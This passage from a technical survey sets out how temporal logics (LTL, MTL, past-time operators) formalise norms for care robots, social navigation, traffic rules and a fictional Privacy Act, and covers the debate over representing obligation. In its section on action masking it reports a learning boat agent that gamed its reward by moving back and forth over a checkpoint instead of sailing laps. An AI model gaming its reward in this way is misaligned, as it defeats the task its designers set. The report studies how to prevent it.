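| Not again until | Give no second dose before the next reminder | G(medicine → X(reminder R ¬medicine)) |

In the last formula, X skips the step when the dose is given. Without it, the formula would forbid the dose that triggers it. On a finite log, X has to be the weak next operator, or any dose at the last step would count as a violation.

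Even for N1, the static rule works only when nothing goes wrong. If the line is busy at 02:00:00, the rule no longer applies at 02:00:30 because the alarm started earlier, but the formula still requires a call by 02:02:00.

Kasenberg and colleagues write the first half of their consent norm as "care U withdrawal", which is false if the patient never withdraws consent. This causes no problem in their simulation, where signals keep arriving at random, but a real care robot would need the release operator instead of until (U).

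### Flags and timers

A rule about the present state can also depend on the past if the rule base has a memory, and giving it one is already common practice. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop in which the state includes whether the agent has bought the trinket it is holding. With that flag, "do not leave with an unpaid trinket" becomes a rule about the present state, even though the purchase happened earlier.

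N3 needs two flags and a timer:

1. When the reminder comes, turn on "dose due" and start the timer at zero.
2. When the robot hands over the medicine, turn off "dose due".
3. When "dose due" is on and the timer passes 10 minutes, turn it off and turn on "notice due".
4. When the robot tells the carer, turn off "notice due".
5. When "notice due" is on and the timer passes 15 minutes, turn it off and record a violation.

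Two more rules make the robot fetch medicine while "dose due" is on and contact the carer while "notice due" is on. In the first section's log, "dose due" turns on at 20:00, "notice due" replaces it just after 20:10, and the notice at 20:14 turns "notice due" off in time. The rules also distinguish Monday from Tuesday, because "dose due" is off at 20:05 on Monday and on at 20:05 on Tuesday.

So the objection is right that flags and timers can do what the formula does. Kasenberg and colleagues discuss a version of it as "Add it to the state space". They reply that a robot that still has to learn its norms cannot know in advance which facts to record, and that knowing which facts matter is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording everything would not help either, because the robot would then never be in the same state twice. This is a good reply for a learning robot, but it has little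 force for N3, which the designer has already written down.

For a known norm, the difficulty is getting the flags right, and the five rules above contain a mistake. Suppose the reminder repeats at 20:06 and the robot hands over the medicine at 20:12. Rule 1 restarts the timer at 20:06, so at 20:12 it shows six minutes, and the robot treats the dose as on time and tells nobody. But the ten minutes from the first reminder ran out at 20:10, and the robot should have told the carer by 20:15. Ignoring reminders while "dose due" is on would fix this error, but if no dose had come by 20:10, the robot would turn off "dose due" and forget the second reminder, whose own deadline is 20:16.

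An algorithm can derive the right memory from the formula by working out, after each step, what remains to be met. For the first half of N3, with one step per minute, F[0, 10 min] medicine becomes F[0, 9 min] medicine after a minute without medicine, then F[0, 8 min] medicine, and so on down to F[0, 0] medicine. One more step without medicine makes it false. These remainders are the states of the automaton. At 20:06, F[0, 4 min] medicine remains from the first reminder, and the second reminder adds F[0, 10 min] medicine. Together they reduce to F[0, 4 min] medicine, since a dose within four minutes is also a dose within ten. The automaton therefore keeps the earlier deadline, whereas Rule 1 kept the later one. It has twelve states: nothing due, ten different amounts of time left, and violated.

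The second half of N3 can be written G(reminder → (F[0, 10 min] medicine ∨ F[10 min, 15 min] tell)), which requires a notice only if the dose did not come in time. At 20:06 two remainders are pending:

- medicine within 4 minutes, or a notice between 4 and 9 minutes from now
- medicine within 10 minutes, or a notice between 10 and 15 minutes from now

Neither implies the other, so the automaton keeps both. The hand-written rules had only one timer and could not.

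The automaton's memory is like flags and timers, but nobody has to design it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) attaches such automata to learning agents, which could not otherwise act differently at different stages of a task. In one example, a party robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The ban on alcohol is a static rule, but to follow the rest the robot must remember whether each guest has had a drink and whether they have had a snack, so a programmer would need 40 flags for 20 guests.

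A formula can also be checked automatically. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that an algorithm can decide whether one LTLf formula implies another, though it may be slow on large formulas. Rules with a few flags and bounded timers can be analysed automatically too, but the analyst needs a separate statement of what the rules should achieve. A programmer who prefers flags can still write the formula and compare the two on thousands of random logs, which would soon turn up a case like the repeated reminder.

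### What LTL cannot express

Flags can express some norms that LTL cannot. The first section mentioned a norm that requires a tablet every second day and allows one on the days in between. In *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, Wolper (1983) proved that no LTL formula expresses this kind of requirement. His theorem concerns traces on which a proposition is true at every step except one. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces in which more than n steps come before the exception.

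Suppose the resident must take a tablet on day 1, day 3, day 5 and so on. If she takes one every day except day 100, she keeps to the norm, but if the only day she misses is day 101, she breaks it. A formula with 98 or fewer "next" operators has the same truth value in both cases, so it is wrong about one of them. A formula with more "next" operators fails in the same way on later days. For a course of 30 days, the designer can list the days.

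Wolper also showed that one hidden flag that alternates between true and false at each step is enough to express the norm. If the robot's calendar supplies a proposition "odd day", the formula is G(odd day → tablet). Operators that look backwards, which a later section covers, cannot replace the flag, since De Giacomo et al. (2020) report in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that these operators have the same expressive power as LTLf.

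Linear dynamic logic (LDL) removes the limit without a flag by putting a pattern inside the temporal operator, so that "always" covers only the steps the pattern reaches. The tablet norm becomes [(true; true)*] tablet, where "true; true" stands for any two steps and the star for any number of repetitions. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that the finite-trace version, LDLf, can express everything a finite automaton can recognise, and that deciding satisfiability is in the same complexity class as for LTLf. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, get the same expressive power by writing automata directly into the formula.

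LTL can count up to a fixed number, but the formulas are clumsy. "At most two doses" is ¬F(medicine ∧ X F(medicine ∧ X F medicine)), and each further dose adds another layer. Counting within a window is worse. Suppose at most 6 of any 60 consecutive one-minute readings may be loud. A formula that lists every forbidden set of seven loud readings has about 386 million entries for each window. Sharing the repeated parts cuts this to a few hundred, but the formula is still hard to read. Averages have the same problem, because a basic STL statement refers to the signal at a single moment. In practice, a designer would compute the running count or average outside the logic and feed it in as another signal.

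Even LDLf cannot express some norms that require counting, such as the norm that the robot must not speak more often than the resident over an evening. The resident may have spoken 0, 1, 2, … or n times, which makes n + 1 cases, so an automaton with n states must reach the same state in two of them, say 3 and 8. If the robot then speaks 8 times, the automaton gives the same verdict in both cases, although the robot broke the norm only if the resident spoke 3 times.

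LTL also describes only what happens, not what could have happened. De Giacomo and Vardi note that a formula can require that an action's precondition held whenever the action occurred, but cannot express that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds. For the same reason, LTL cannot express the norm "The resident must always be able to reach the front door." Branching-time logics can, because they describe a tree of possible futures.

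No extension of the logic helps with facts that the robot cannot sense. If the resident takes a tablet from her own drawer while the robot is in the kitchen, the robot's trace is the same as if she had taken nothing. By the two-histories argument, neither a temporal formula nor any set of flags can then distinguish the two cases. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their method relies on propositions that capture the morally relevant signals, and note that reward-based methods similarly rely on hand-picked features. Tumova and colleagues list probabilistic versions of STL for robots that are uncertain about the world, but even these need some sensor reading that differs between the two cases.

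### Social navigation

Research on robots that move among people has mostly not used temporal logic. *SoGuDiff* (2026) describes personal space as the most widely modelled social norm, and weighted terms in a navigation cost as the long-established way to encode such norms. Distance to a person is part of the present state, so a static rule suits it well.

Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*, state their norms in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists". Their system, NaviWM, guides a language model that chooses the robot's movements. It has four constraints:

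- Keep the distance that suits what each person is doing, such as walking or talking.
- Keep a minimum distance from everyone.
- Do not collide.
- Finish within a maximum time.

The system first looks for an action that meets all four constraints, then drops one of the distance constraints, then the other instead, and finally both. Each of the first three levels includes every constraint in the fourth, so the formula requiring at least one level to hold is logically equivalent to "no collision and on time". The preference for polite behaviour comes only from the order in which the program tries the levels. Every level includes the deadline, so a robot in a hurry may pass too close to people but may not arrive late.

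These constraints can require a robot to stay 1.5 metres from two people while they talk, but not to stay away for five minutes after interrupting them, or to let whoever reached the door first go through first. The only deadline is the time limit on the whole task, and no event during the task can start another. The scene description given to the language model includes changes in speed and distance since the last step, but nothing older.

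NaviWM's first-order rules cannot express N3 because their variables stand for robots, people and activities rather than moments. According to De Giacomo and Vardi, LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over ordered traces, where variables do stand for moments. Adding moments to NaviWM, and a way to measure the time between them, would be enough to write N3 in first-order logic.

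Wang and colleagues' experiments do not test norms of this kind. They measure success, path length, time taken and two counts of social intrusion, none of which would show whether a robot broke a promise to come back in ten minutes. With GPT-5 as the language model, NaviWM raised the success rate from 0.6 to 1.0 among five simulated people and from 0.4 to 0.8 among ten. Among ten people, uncomfortable interactions fell from 87 to 72, but breaches of activity-dependent preferences rose from 170 to 185. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to longer runs, since the model without NaviWM often failed early.

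Other recent work uses a little more history or none. *SocialNav* (2025) gives its model four past positions with the matching images, plus the current position and the goal, so the model cannot distinguish two histories that differ only before the earliest of those positions. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for unspoken norms such as queuing or turning off a tap, supplies a view of the present scene and an ordinary goal. Even the duty to "return shared objects", which exists because someone took the object earlier, has to be recognisable from that view.

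A robot can use both approaches. In *EvoPlan* (2026), high-level rules help decide whether to accept an instruction, and an STL constraint then applies to the whole trace while the robot carries it out.

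## How are norms that depend on past events written?

The formulas so far start at a trigger and constrain what happens afterwards. Some norms are easier to write by starting when the robot is about to act and looking back. One example is "do not ask the resident again if she declined in the last hour", because whether the robot may ask depends only on what has already happened.

### The past operators

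LTL's future operators have counterparts that refer to the past. The table gives the four main ones, each with one trace where the formula is true at the last step and one where it is false at that step.

| Formula | True at a step when | True at the end of | False at the end of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y call ("yesterday") | the robot called at the previous step | –, –, call, – | –, –, –, call |
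| O call ("once") | the robot called at this step or an earlier one | call, –, –, – | –, –, –, – |
| H quiet ("historically") | the robot was quiet at this step and every earlier one | quiet, quiet, quiet | quiet, –, quiet |
| quiet S sleep ("since") | the resident fell asleep at this step or an earlier one, and the robot has been quiet at every step after that | –, sleep, quiet, quiet | sleep, quiet, –, quiet |

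Formally, φ S ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k ≤ i and φ is true at every step j with k < j ≤ i. The other two long-range operators can be defined using S, with O φ meaning "true S φ" and H φ meaning ¬O¬φ. Y φ is always false at the first step, so ¬Y true holds only at that step and can mark the start of the log.

Time bounds work as in MTL. O[0, 3 s] alarm is true if the alarm started at some moment in the last three seconds, and H[0, 20 min] quiet is true if the robot has been quiet for the last 20 minutes. Robotics texts often leave these operators out. For example, the 2026 tutorial by Tumova and colleagues defines LTL and STL with future operators only.

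### Writing norms with them

The norm about asking is G(ask → ¬O[0, 1 h] declined). If the resident declines at 19:10, the robot may ask again after 20:10.

The norm "whoever has waited longest is served first" can be written using only the order in which people arrived. Suppose Ann and Ben are waiting. Ben has waited longer than Ann exactly when, at some moment, he was waiting and she was not, and he has been waiting ever since. The norm for serving Ann is G(serve Ann → ¬(Ben waits S (Ben waits ∧ ¬Ann waits))), and the norm for serving Ben swaps the names. If the two arrive in the same step, the robot may serve either. If Ann leaves and comes back, she loses her place. A queue of five people needs 20 such formulas, one for each ordered pair. A person must count as waiting during the step in which the robot serves them.

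Past operators also help when the resident takes her medicine just before the reminder. If the reminder comes at 20:00, a dose at 19:55 satisfies the formula G(reminder → (O[0, 1 h] medicine ∨ F[0, 10 min] medicine)), but yesterday's dose does not.

### How a program evaluates a past formula

A program can evaluate "since" without storing the log, because φ S ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)). In words, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The program needs only the present state and one bit recording whether φ S ψ was true at the previous step.

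The care robot from the previous section may give care only if the patient's last signal was consent. The norm is G(care → (¬withdraw S consent)).

| Step | Signal | Stored bit | ψ ∨ (φ ∧ stored bit) | Value now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | false | false ∨ (true ∧ false) | false |
| 2 | consent | false | true ∨ (true ∧ false) | true |
| 3 | – | true | false ∨ (true ∧ true) | true |
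| 4 | withdraw | true | false ∨ (false ∧ true) | false |
| 5 | – | false | false ∨ (true ∧ false) | false |

Each value becomes the stored bit of the next step. The robot may give care at steps 2 and 3. It keeps its permission if it skips a round to recharge, because the bit depends on the patient's signals and not on the robot's last action. If the patient consents and withdraws in the same step, the value is true, since consent alone is enough. A safer version is ¬withdraw S (consent ∧ ¬withdraw).

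*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) proves that the same method works for every pure-past formula (one with only past operators). A program can evaluate the formula from the present state and one stored bit for each "yesterday" and each "since" in it. The five-person queue therefore needs 20 bits, however long it has been running.

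Time bounds require more memory. With one step per minute, O[0, 1 h] declined could be written as 60 nested "yesterday" operators, which need 60 bits, but storing the time of the last refusal takes less memory. A window that leaves out the recent past, such as O[1 h, 2 h] declined, needs a list of refusal times, because the latest refusal may be too recent to count while an earlier one still counts.

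### What past operators add

Past operators add no expressive power to LTL. *Modeling Time in Computing*, a 2008 survey, notes that by Gabbay's separation theorem, any LTL formula with past operators can be rewritten as a future-only formula with the same truth value at the start of the trace. But when time takes real-number values, MTL with past operators can express more than MTL without them.

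Past operators make some LTL formulas much shorter. Suppose the front door must be as it was at the start of the log whenever ten lamps are all as they were then. With past operators, O(¬Y true ∧ lamp) gives a lamp's starting value, so eleven such terms are enough, ten for the lamps and one for the door. The obvious future-only formula lists all 1,024 combinations of lamps. Markey (2003) showed in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct* that removing past operators makes some formulas grow exponentially, so clever rewriting can't always avoid the extra length.

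Artale, Geatti and colleagues prove in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* that some properties have exponentially shorter formulas in pure-past LTL, and others in LTL over finite words. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the best known translations between the two can cause triply exponential growth in formula length. They recommend pure-past logic for properties that people naturally describe in terms of the past.

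A pure-past formula has a definite value at every step, which is the more useful property for a robot in the middle of a task. The previous section's formula for the ban on a second dose, G(medicine → X(reminder R ¬medicine)), attaches the ban to the first dose, when nobody yet knows whether the robot will keep to it. The equivalent G(medicine → ¬Y(¬reminder S medicine)) attaches the ban to the second dose. Before giving that dose, the robot can check whether a reminder has come since the last one, and nothing it does later changes the answer. Permissions and prohibitions usually have this form, because someone has to decide at the moment of action whether the action is allowed.

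Past-time formulas are less suited to obligations to act. The formula ¬call S (alarm ∧ ¬call) is true exactly while an alarm has gone unanswered, so the robot can use it to detect that a call is due, but the formula doesn't make the robot call.

### Action masking

*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses pure-past formulas to limit what a learning agent can do. The designer writes one formula for each action. At every step, a program evaluates the formulas from the present state and the stored bits. The agent can choose only among actions whose formulas are true, so it cannot break the norm during or after training. The formulas may refer to facts that the agent does not perceive. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that obey the formulas, as long as at least one action is always available.

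One of their experiments uses the party robot from the previous section, on a 5×5 grid with four guests. The formula for "serve" uses "once" to check whether the guest has already had a snack or a drink. They compared the mask with a restraining bolt, which gives the robot extra reward for keeping the norms (a later section covers such rewards). Over ten runs of 4,000 iterations, the robot with the bolt broke the norms a median of 164.5 times. The robot with the mask could not break them, and it learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner.

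In another experiment, a boat should sail clockwise laps but earns more reward by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. Without a mask, the agent learned to do that and scored 0 out of a possible 100 for its laps. With a mask that permits each direction only after certain checkpoints, it learned to sail the laps correctly. This is weaker evidence than the party experiment, because the mask almost completely determines which way the boat goes.

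A mask also requires the designer to work out the condition for each action by hand, which can lead to mistakes. A shield, an older method, instead computes the permitted actions from a norm about the system's behaviour and a model of the environment, but this computation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the norm.

In one example, a controller must keep a water tank above 0 and below 100 litres and leave the valve in each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve can add 2 litres a second, so the formula permits "open" only at 93 litres or less, to leave room for three seconds of inflow. Suppose the controller picks "open" or "close" every second, as the formulas suggest, and opens the valve at 93 litres. A second later the tank may hold 95 litres. The controller then has no permitted action, because the level is too high for "open" and the three-second rule forbids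 "close". The limit for leaving an open valve open should be 97 litres.

### Traffic rules on German interstates

Formalized traffic rules can be tested on real behaviour. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote nine rules for German interstates in MTL. They based the rules on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They stated each rule in precise plain language before writing its formula, so that lawyers could check the wording.

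Their safe-distance rule, with shortened names, is:

G((ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cutting in ∧ P ¬cutting in)) → safe distance)

A driver must keep a safe distance from the car ahead unless that car started to cut in during the last three seconds. The rule applies separately to every car within sensor range. Here "ahead" means in front in the same lane, and P ("previously") is the "yesterday" operator.

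The part with P picks out the step at which the manoeuvre starts, when the other car is cutting in but was not a step earlier. Without it, the three seconds would start again at every step of a slow lane change. A car counts as cutting in if it occupies the driver's lane and at least one other, and is heading towards the driver's side. Read literally, this includes a car already ahead that drifts over the line and steers back, so the driver behind it gets another three seconds.

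The three seconds is one of Maierhofer and colleagues' "user-defined" parameters, not a value from the law. The others include a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the driver's own car and 10.5 m/s² for other cars. The reaction time and braking limits are also used to calculate the safe distance, which is the following car's braking distance minus the leading car's, plus the distance the following car covers during the reaction time. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a human, it would be about 32 metres.

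They tested eight of the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German highways, each several seconds long.

| Rule | Vehicles that satisfied it |
| --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake without need | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not stop; do not turn or reverse; form an emergency lane | 100% each |
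| All eight | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores mean little because the situations those rules cover did not come up in the recordings. The violation rates add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of the vehicles broke at least one rule. At most about 2% therefore broke more than one, so the tailgaters and speeders were mostly different drivers.

The test cannot show whether the formulas match the law. No lawyer or court judged the recorded drivers, so a low score may mean that many people drive illegally or that a formula is stricter than the law. For safe distance, illegal driving is the more plausible explanation because an 11-metre gap is lenient at that speed.

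### Intersections and later work

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, the follow-up by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), adds the "since" operator (S) to express the rule that a driver who can stop before the intersection must not cross on yellow. The relevant part of the formula is G((yellow ∧ (can stop S ¬yellow)) → ¬cross), where "can stop" means the driver can stop without braking harder than 4 m/s².

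Read literally, this formula allows most violations. At 50 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 24 metres to stop. Suppose the light turns yellow when the car is 50 metres away and the driver keeps going. When she crosses, she can no longer stop, so "can stop S ¬yellow" is false and the formula does not forbid the crossing. The condition "yellow S (yellow ∧ can stop)" would forbid it, because it is true if she could have stopped at some moment since the light turned yellow.

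The intersection rules were tested on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. About 90% of the recorded vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, which is low because most of them never passed a stop sign and so couldn't break it. Those that failed mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just after the line. In simulated traffic, about 18% broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

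Other researchers have formalised traffic rules without past operators. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) formalises overtaking rules in future-only LTL and expresses exceptions as part of a premise about the current state. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions against traffic rules in LTLf, including the safe-distance rule, because rules in a prompt can be ambiguous. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) turns temporal-logic rules for road and sea traffic into numerical scores.

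*NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates statutes into LTLf automatically and is reported to capture the necessary temporal meaning of 83.9% of the Virginia traffic-law sections evaluated. One published example is the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. The formula requires the driver to stop at the edge "eventually", so a driver who blocks an ambulance and parks at the kerb an hour later satisfies it. A bounded past operator closes this gap. The formula G(H[0, 10 s] ambulance approaching → stopped at the edge) gives the driver ten seconds to pull over and ends the duty once the ambulance has passed. (The exception for a police officer's directions would go into the premise.)

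### How long to remember

The intersection rules do not limit how far back a past event can count. A driver who passes a stop sign must have stood at a stop line for three seconds at some point. If the log covers a whole trip, one proper stop at the first sign satisfies the rule at every later sign. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff avoid this by assuming that the scenario contains only one intersection, and they suggest updating the scenario often in a real car. How far back the rule reaches then depends on how someone divides the log, which the formula does not show. The "since" operator can put the limit in the formula. If "halt" is true when the car has stood at the line for three seconds, the condition Y(¬pass S halt) requires a halt after the car last passed a stop line.

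Ending the memory at an event is often more natural than ending it at a time. G(ask → ¬(¬wake S declined)) forbids the robot to ask if the resident has declined since last waking, so refusals expire each morning. *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) studies a more general operator that makes a formula ignore everything before the point where it is applied. Formulas with this operator can be exponentially shorter than those in LTL with ordinary past operators, but checking a system against them is EXPSPACE-complete rather than in PSPACE.

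*Discounting in LTL* (2014) defines a version of "since" in which older events weigh less. Suppose a refusal loses half its weight every hour and the robot may ask again once the weight is below 0.3. This is equivalent to a fixed window of about 1 hour 44 minutes, but the designer has to choose two arbitrary numbers, the half-life and the threshold, instead of one. The definition takes the largest weight instead of adding the weights, so five refusals count no more than the latest one. A resident who has refused five times would probably expect the robot to take that into account, which requires a norm that counts refusals.

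### Events the robot never observed

A past formula depends on what the robot has recorded, and a robot that has just started has no record. At the first step, "once declined" is false unless the resident declines at that moment, so a robot that restarts at 20:00 may ask again at 20:01 even though she declined at 19:50. If a norm instead requires a past permission, a restarted care robot withholds care until the patient consents again. "Historically" causes a different error because it covers only the present at the first step. If a car's log starts when an ambulance is already approaching, the ten-second rule requires the car to be at the edge immediately.

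The interstate recordings have the same problem. If a car began to cut in before the recording started, the start of the manoeuvre is missing from the data, so the driver doesn't get the three seconds. The recordings are only a few seconds long, so some of the 37% who failed the safe-distance rule may have failed for this reason.

One remedy is to record when the robot was watching. The norm G(ask → (H[0, 1 h] watching ∧ ¬O[0, 1 h] declined)) permits a question only if the robot observed the whole last hour, provided that the log counts time spent switched off as time not watching. The robot therefore may not ask a question for an hour after every gap.

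A program can also store the value "unknown". If the care robot misses a step, the value of ¬withdraw S consent becomes unknown until the robot next sees a consent or a withdrawal. The value of the party robot's "once served" is harder to recover. If the robot had not served a guest before the gap, it cannot rule out that someone served the guest during the gap, however long it watches afterwards.

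Published work mostly assumes that no relevant observations are missing. The intersection rules assume an unobstructed view, and Varricchione and colleagues require that the mask can detect every relevant fact. They leave masks with missing observations to future work and point to research on evaluating temporal formulas over incomplete traces.

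## Can temporal logic represent obligation at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a violation specification represents a norm or only identifies the traces that break it. Most of the doubts come from work in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which has operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". LTL has neither, so anyone who uses it alone has to express obligation and permission with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

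### The Privacy Act example

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that the obvious way of doing this gives wrong verdicts. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
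3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap.

Suppose a firm without a court order collects both kinds at once and later destroys the personal information unread. The destruction makes up for the first offence. But the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed. (He calls this a pseudo-empirical check, since only a court or a similar authority could settle the matter.)

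His formalisation treats a ban as a maintenance obligation, so "A is forbidden" becomes G¬A. Deontic logics usually define permission as the absence of a ban, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. His first attempt to formalise Section 2 was (G¬A ∧ A) → GB. This is useless because G includes the present step, so the condition "A never happens from now on, and A happens now" is always false. He therefore defines a new operator, ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if B happens at the same step as some occurrence of A or later. Once he adds the exceptions, he has four formulas.

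| Norm | Formula | What the formula literally means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N1: without an order, A is forbidden, and B makes up for a violation | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, the firm never collects personal information, or it does and destroys it |
| N2: with an order, A is permitted | C → FA | With an order, the firm will collect personal information |
| N3: if A is forbidden, so is D | G¬A → G¬D | If the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information |
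| N4: if A is permitted, so is D | FA → FD | If the firm will collect personal information, it will collect medical information |

The firm's trace is (–, A+D, B, –, …), and C is false throughout. N1 is true because B follows A, N2 is true because there is no order, and N4 is true because both collections happen. The first half of N3, G¬A, is supposed to mean that collecting personal information is banned, but it is false at the first step because the firm breaks the ban at the second. N3 is therefore true whether or not D happens, so breaking the ban on A has removed the ban on D. All four formulas are true at every step, and the firm counts as compliant.

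The formulas also count some compliant firms as violators. N3 is equivalent to FD → FA, so together with N4 it means that either both collections happen or neither does. Governatori notes this side effect and calls it harmless for his purposes. But suppose a second firm illegally collects only personal information and then destroys it, with the trace (–, A, B, –, …). By his own account of the Act this firm is compliant, though to a lesser degree, yet N4 is false on its trace. The formulas are therefore satisfied by the firm that broke two rules but not by this one, which broke one and made up for it. N2 is also false for any firm that obtains a court order and decides not to use it.

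### Classifying the traces directly

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, attribute the problem to the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so N2 and N4 are wrong, and N3 does not distinguish a ban that is in force from one that nobody breaks. They write one formula for each verdict instead.

| Verdict | Formula |
| --- | --- |
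| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) |

On a weakly compliant trace, the firm illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys it each time, and never collects medical information without an order. Every trace gets exactly one of the three verdicts. The first firm's trace is violating, because D happens at the second step without an order, and the second firm's is weakly compliant. Both verdicts are the right ones. (Alechina and colleagues concede that a real law would set a time limit for B, and that "destroyed unread" would be better written as ¬read U destroyed.)

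Governatori anticipates this kind of reply. He grants that only one formalisation fails, and that someone could list the traces that do not breach the norms and derive formulas from them. He considers this useless because people would have to work out which norms apply, and which traces violate them, before writing any formula, and because checking a system against formulas derived from that same system always succeeds.

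The second reason does not apply to the formulas in the table. Alechina and colleagues wrote them from the text of the Act, so a program can check any firm's log against them and may well find a violation. The first reason is stronger. Section 3 of the Act refers to permission to collect personal information, but the formulas contain no such permission. Someone worked out that having the permission is equivalent to C and wrote C instead.

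If parliament amends Section 1 so that the written consent of the person concerned also permits the collection, the effect of Section 3 changes without any edit, because it refers to whatever Section 1 permits. In the table, however, each of the six occurrences of C has to become "C or consent". If someone updates only the parts about personal information, the monitor will wrongly report violations by firms that collect medical information legally. An abbreviation such as "allowed", defined once and used everywhere, would avoid this. But to use it correctly, the author of the formulas must already have seen that Section 3 depends on Section 1, and LTL does not help the author see this.

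Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attributes the disagreement to two ideas of what it means to represent a norm. Alechina and colleagues consider it enough to specify the behaviour that does not violate the norm, while Governatori wants to write the norm as a rule.

### Why no LTL operator means "it is obligatory that"

Neufeld agrees with one side of the dispute that temporal formulas can describe compliant traces, and with the other that no LTL operator can mean "p is obligatory when q" if a formula using it must be true on exactly the traces that comply with the obligation.

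The proof is by contradiction, and the home-care log can illustrate it. Suppose a formula φ means "the robot must call within two minutes of the alarm". The robot did call in time, so the log complies and φ is true of it. The negation, ¬φ, should then mean "the robot need not call within two minutes of the alarm". That statement requires nothing, so the log complies with it too. So ¬φ is also true of the log, which is impossible because no trace can satisfy both a formula and its negation.

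The proof assumes that negating the formula must negate the obligation. Neufeld drops this requirement and keeps compliance specifications such as G(q → p), which describe the traces that comply with an obligation but do not state the obligation itself.

Neufeld's answer to the complaint that people must do the legal reasoning first is to let a program do it. The designer writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. For every combination of true and false propositions, the program uses a theorem prover to find what is obligatory and records the combination if it violates an obligation. It then produces an LTL formula that rules out the recorded combinations. In one example, electricity must be saved when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving it. Of the four combinations of "on" and "empty", only the one where both are true violates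 the obligation, so the formula is G¬(on ∧ empty).

Sections 1 and 3 of the Privacy Act involve three propositions, A, C and D, so there are eight combinations. Three are bad because they have A, D or both without an order. Ruling these out gives a formula equivalent to the "fully compliant" one in the table. After the amendment, the designer would only have to change one rule, add "consent" to the propositions and run the program again.

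The method scales poorly because the number of combinations doubles with every added proposition, so 20 propositions require about a million rounds of reasoning. The output also omits the reasons for a norm. A technician reading G¬(on ∧ empty) can't tell that the lights have to go off to save electricity.

The formulas refer only to states, so the designer has to describe each action as a change of state. In another of Neufeld's examples, a travelling merchant who already carries wood must not cut more. The translation treats moving from "at a tree" to "at wood" as cutting, so it also forbids the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already lying.

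Finally, the method aims at full compliance, so it does not represent Section 2 of the Act. A later section explains why a single formula cannot properly combine a duty with what is owed for breaking it.

### Violation as a fact

In 1958 the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson suggested defining "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if p is false, then V", where V is a proposition standing for a violation or the sanction that follows it. Under this definition, now called the Andersonian reduction, the ban on collecting medical information without an order becomes the trace formula G((¬C ∧ D) → V). Unlike N3, this formula still applies after the firm collects personal information. It is true of the first firm's trace only if V is true at the second step, which records the breach.

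*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) describes how computer scientists first used the idea in dynamic logic, a logic of actions and their results, where an action is forbidden if it would lead to a violation. A single V cannot distinguish violations of different norms. At the first firm's second step, the illegal collection of personal information already makes V true, so collecting medical information as well does not change its value. Later work gave each norm its own numbered violation. With V1 and V3 for Sections 1 and 3, destroying the data can make up for V1 without making up for V3.

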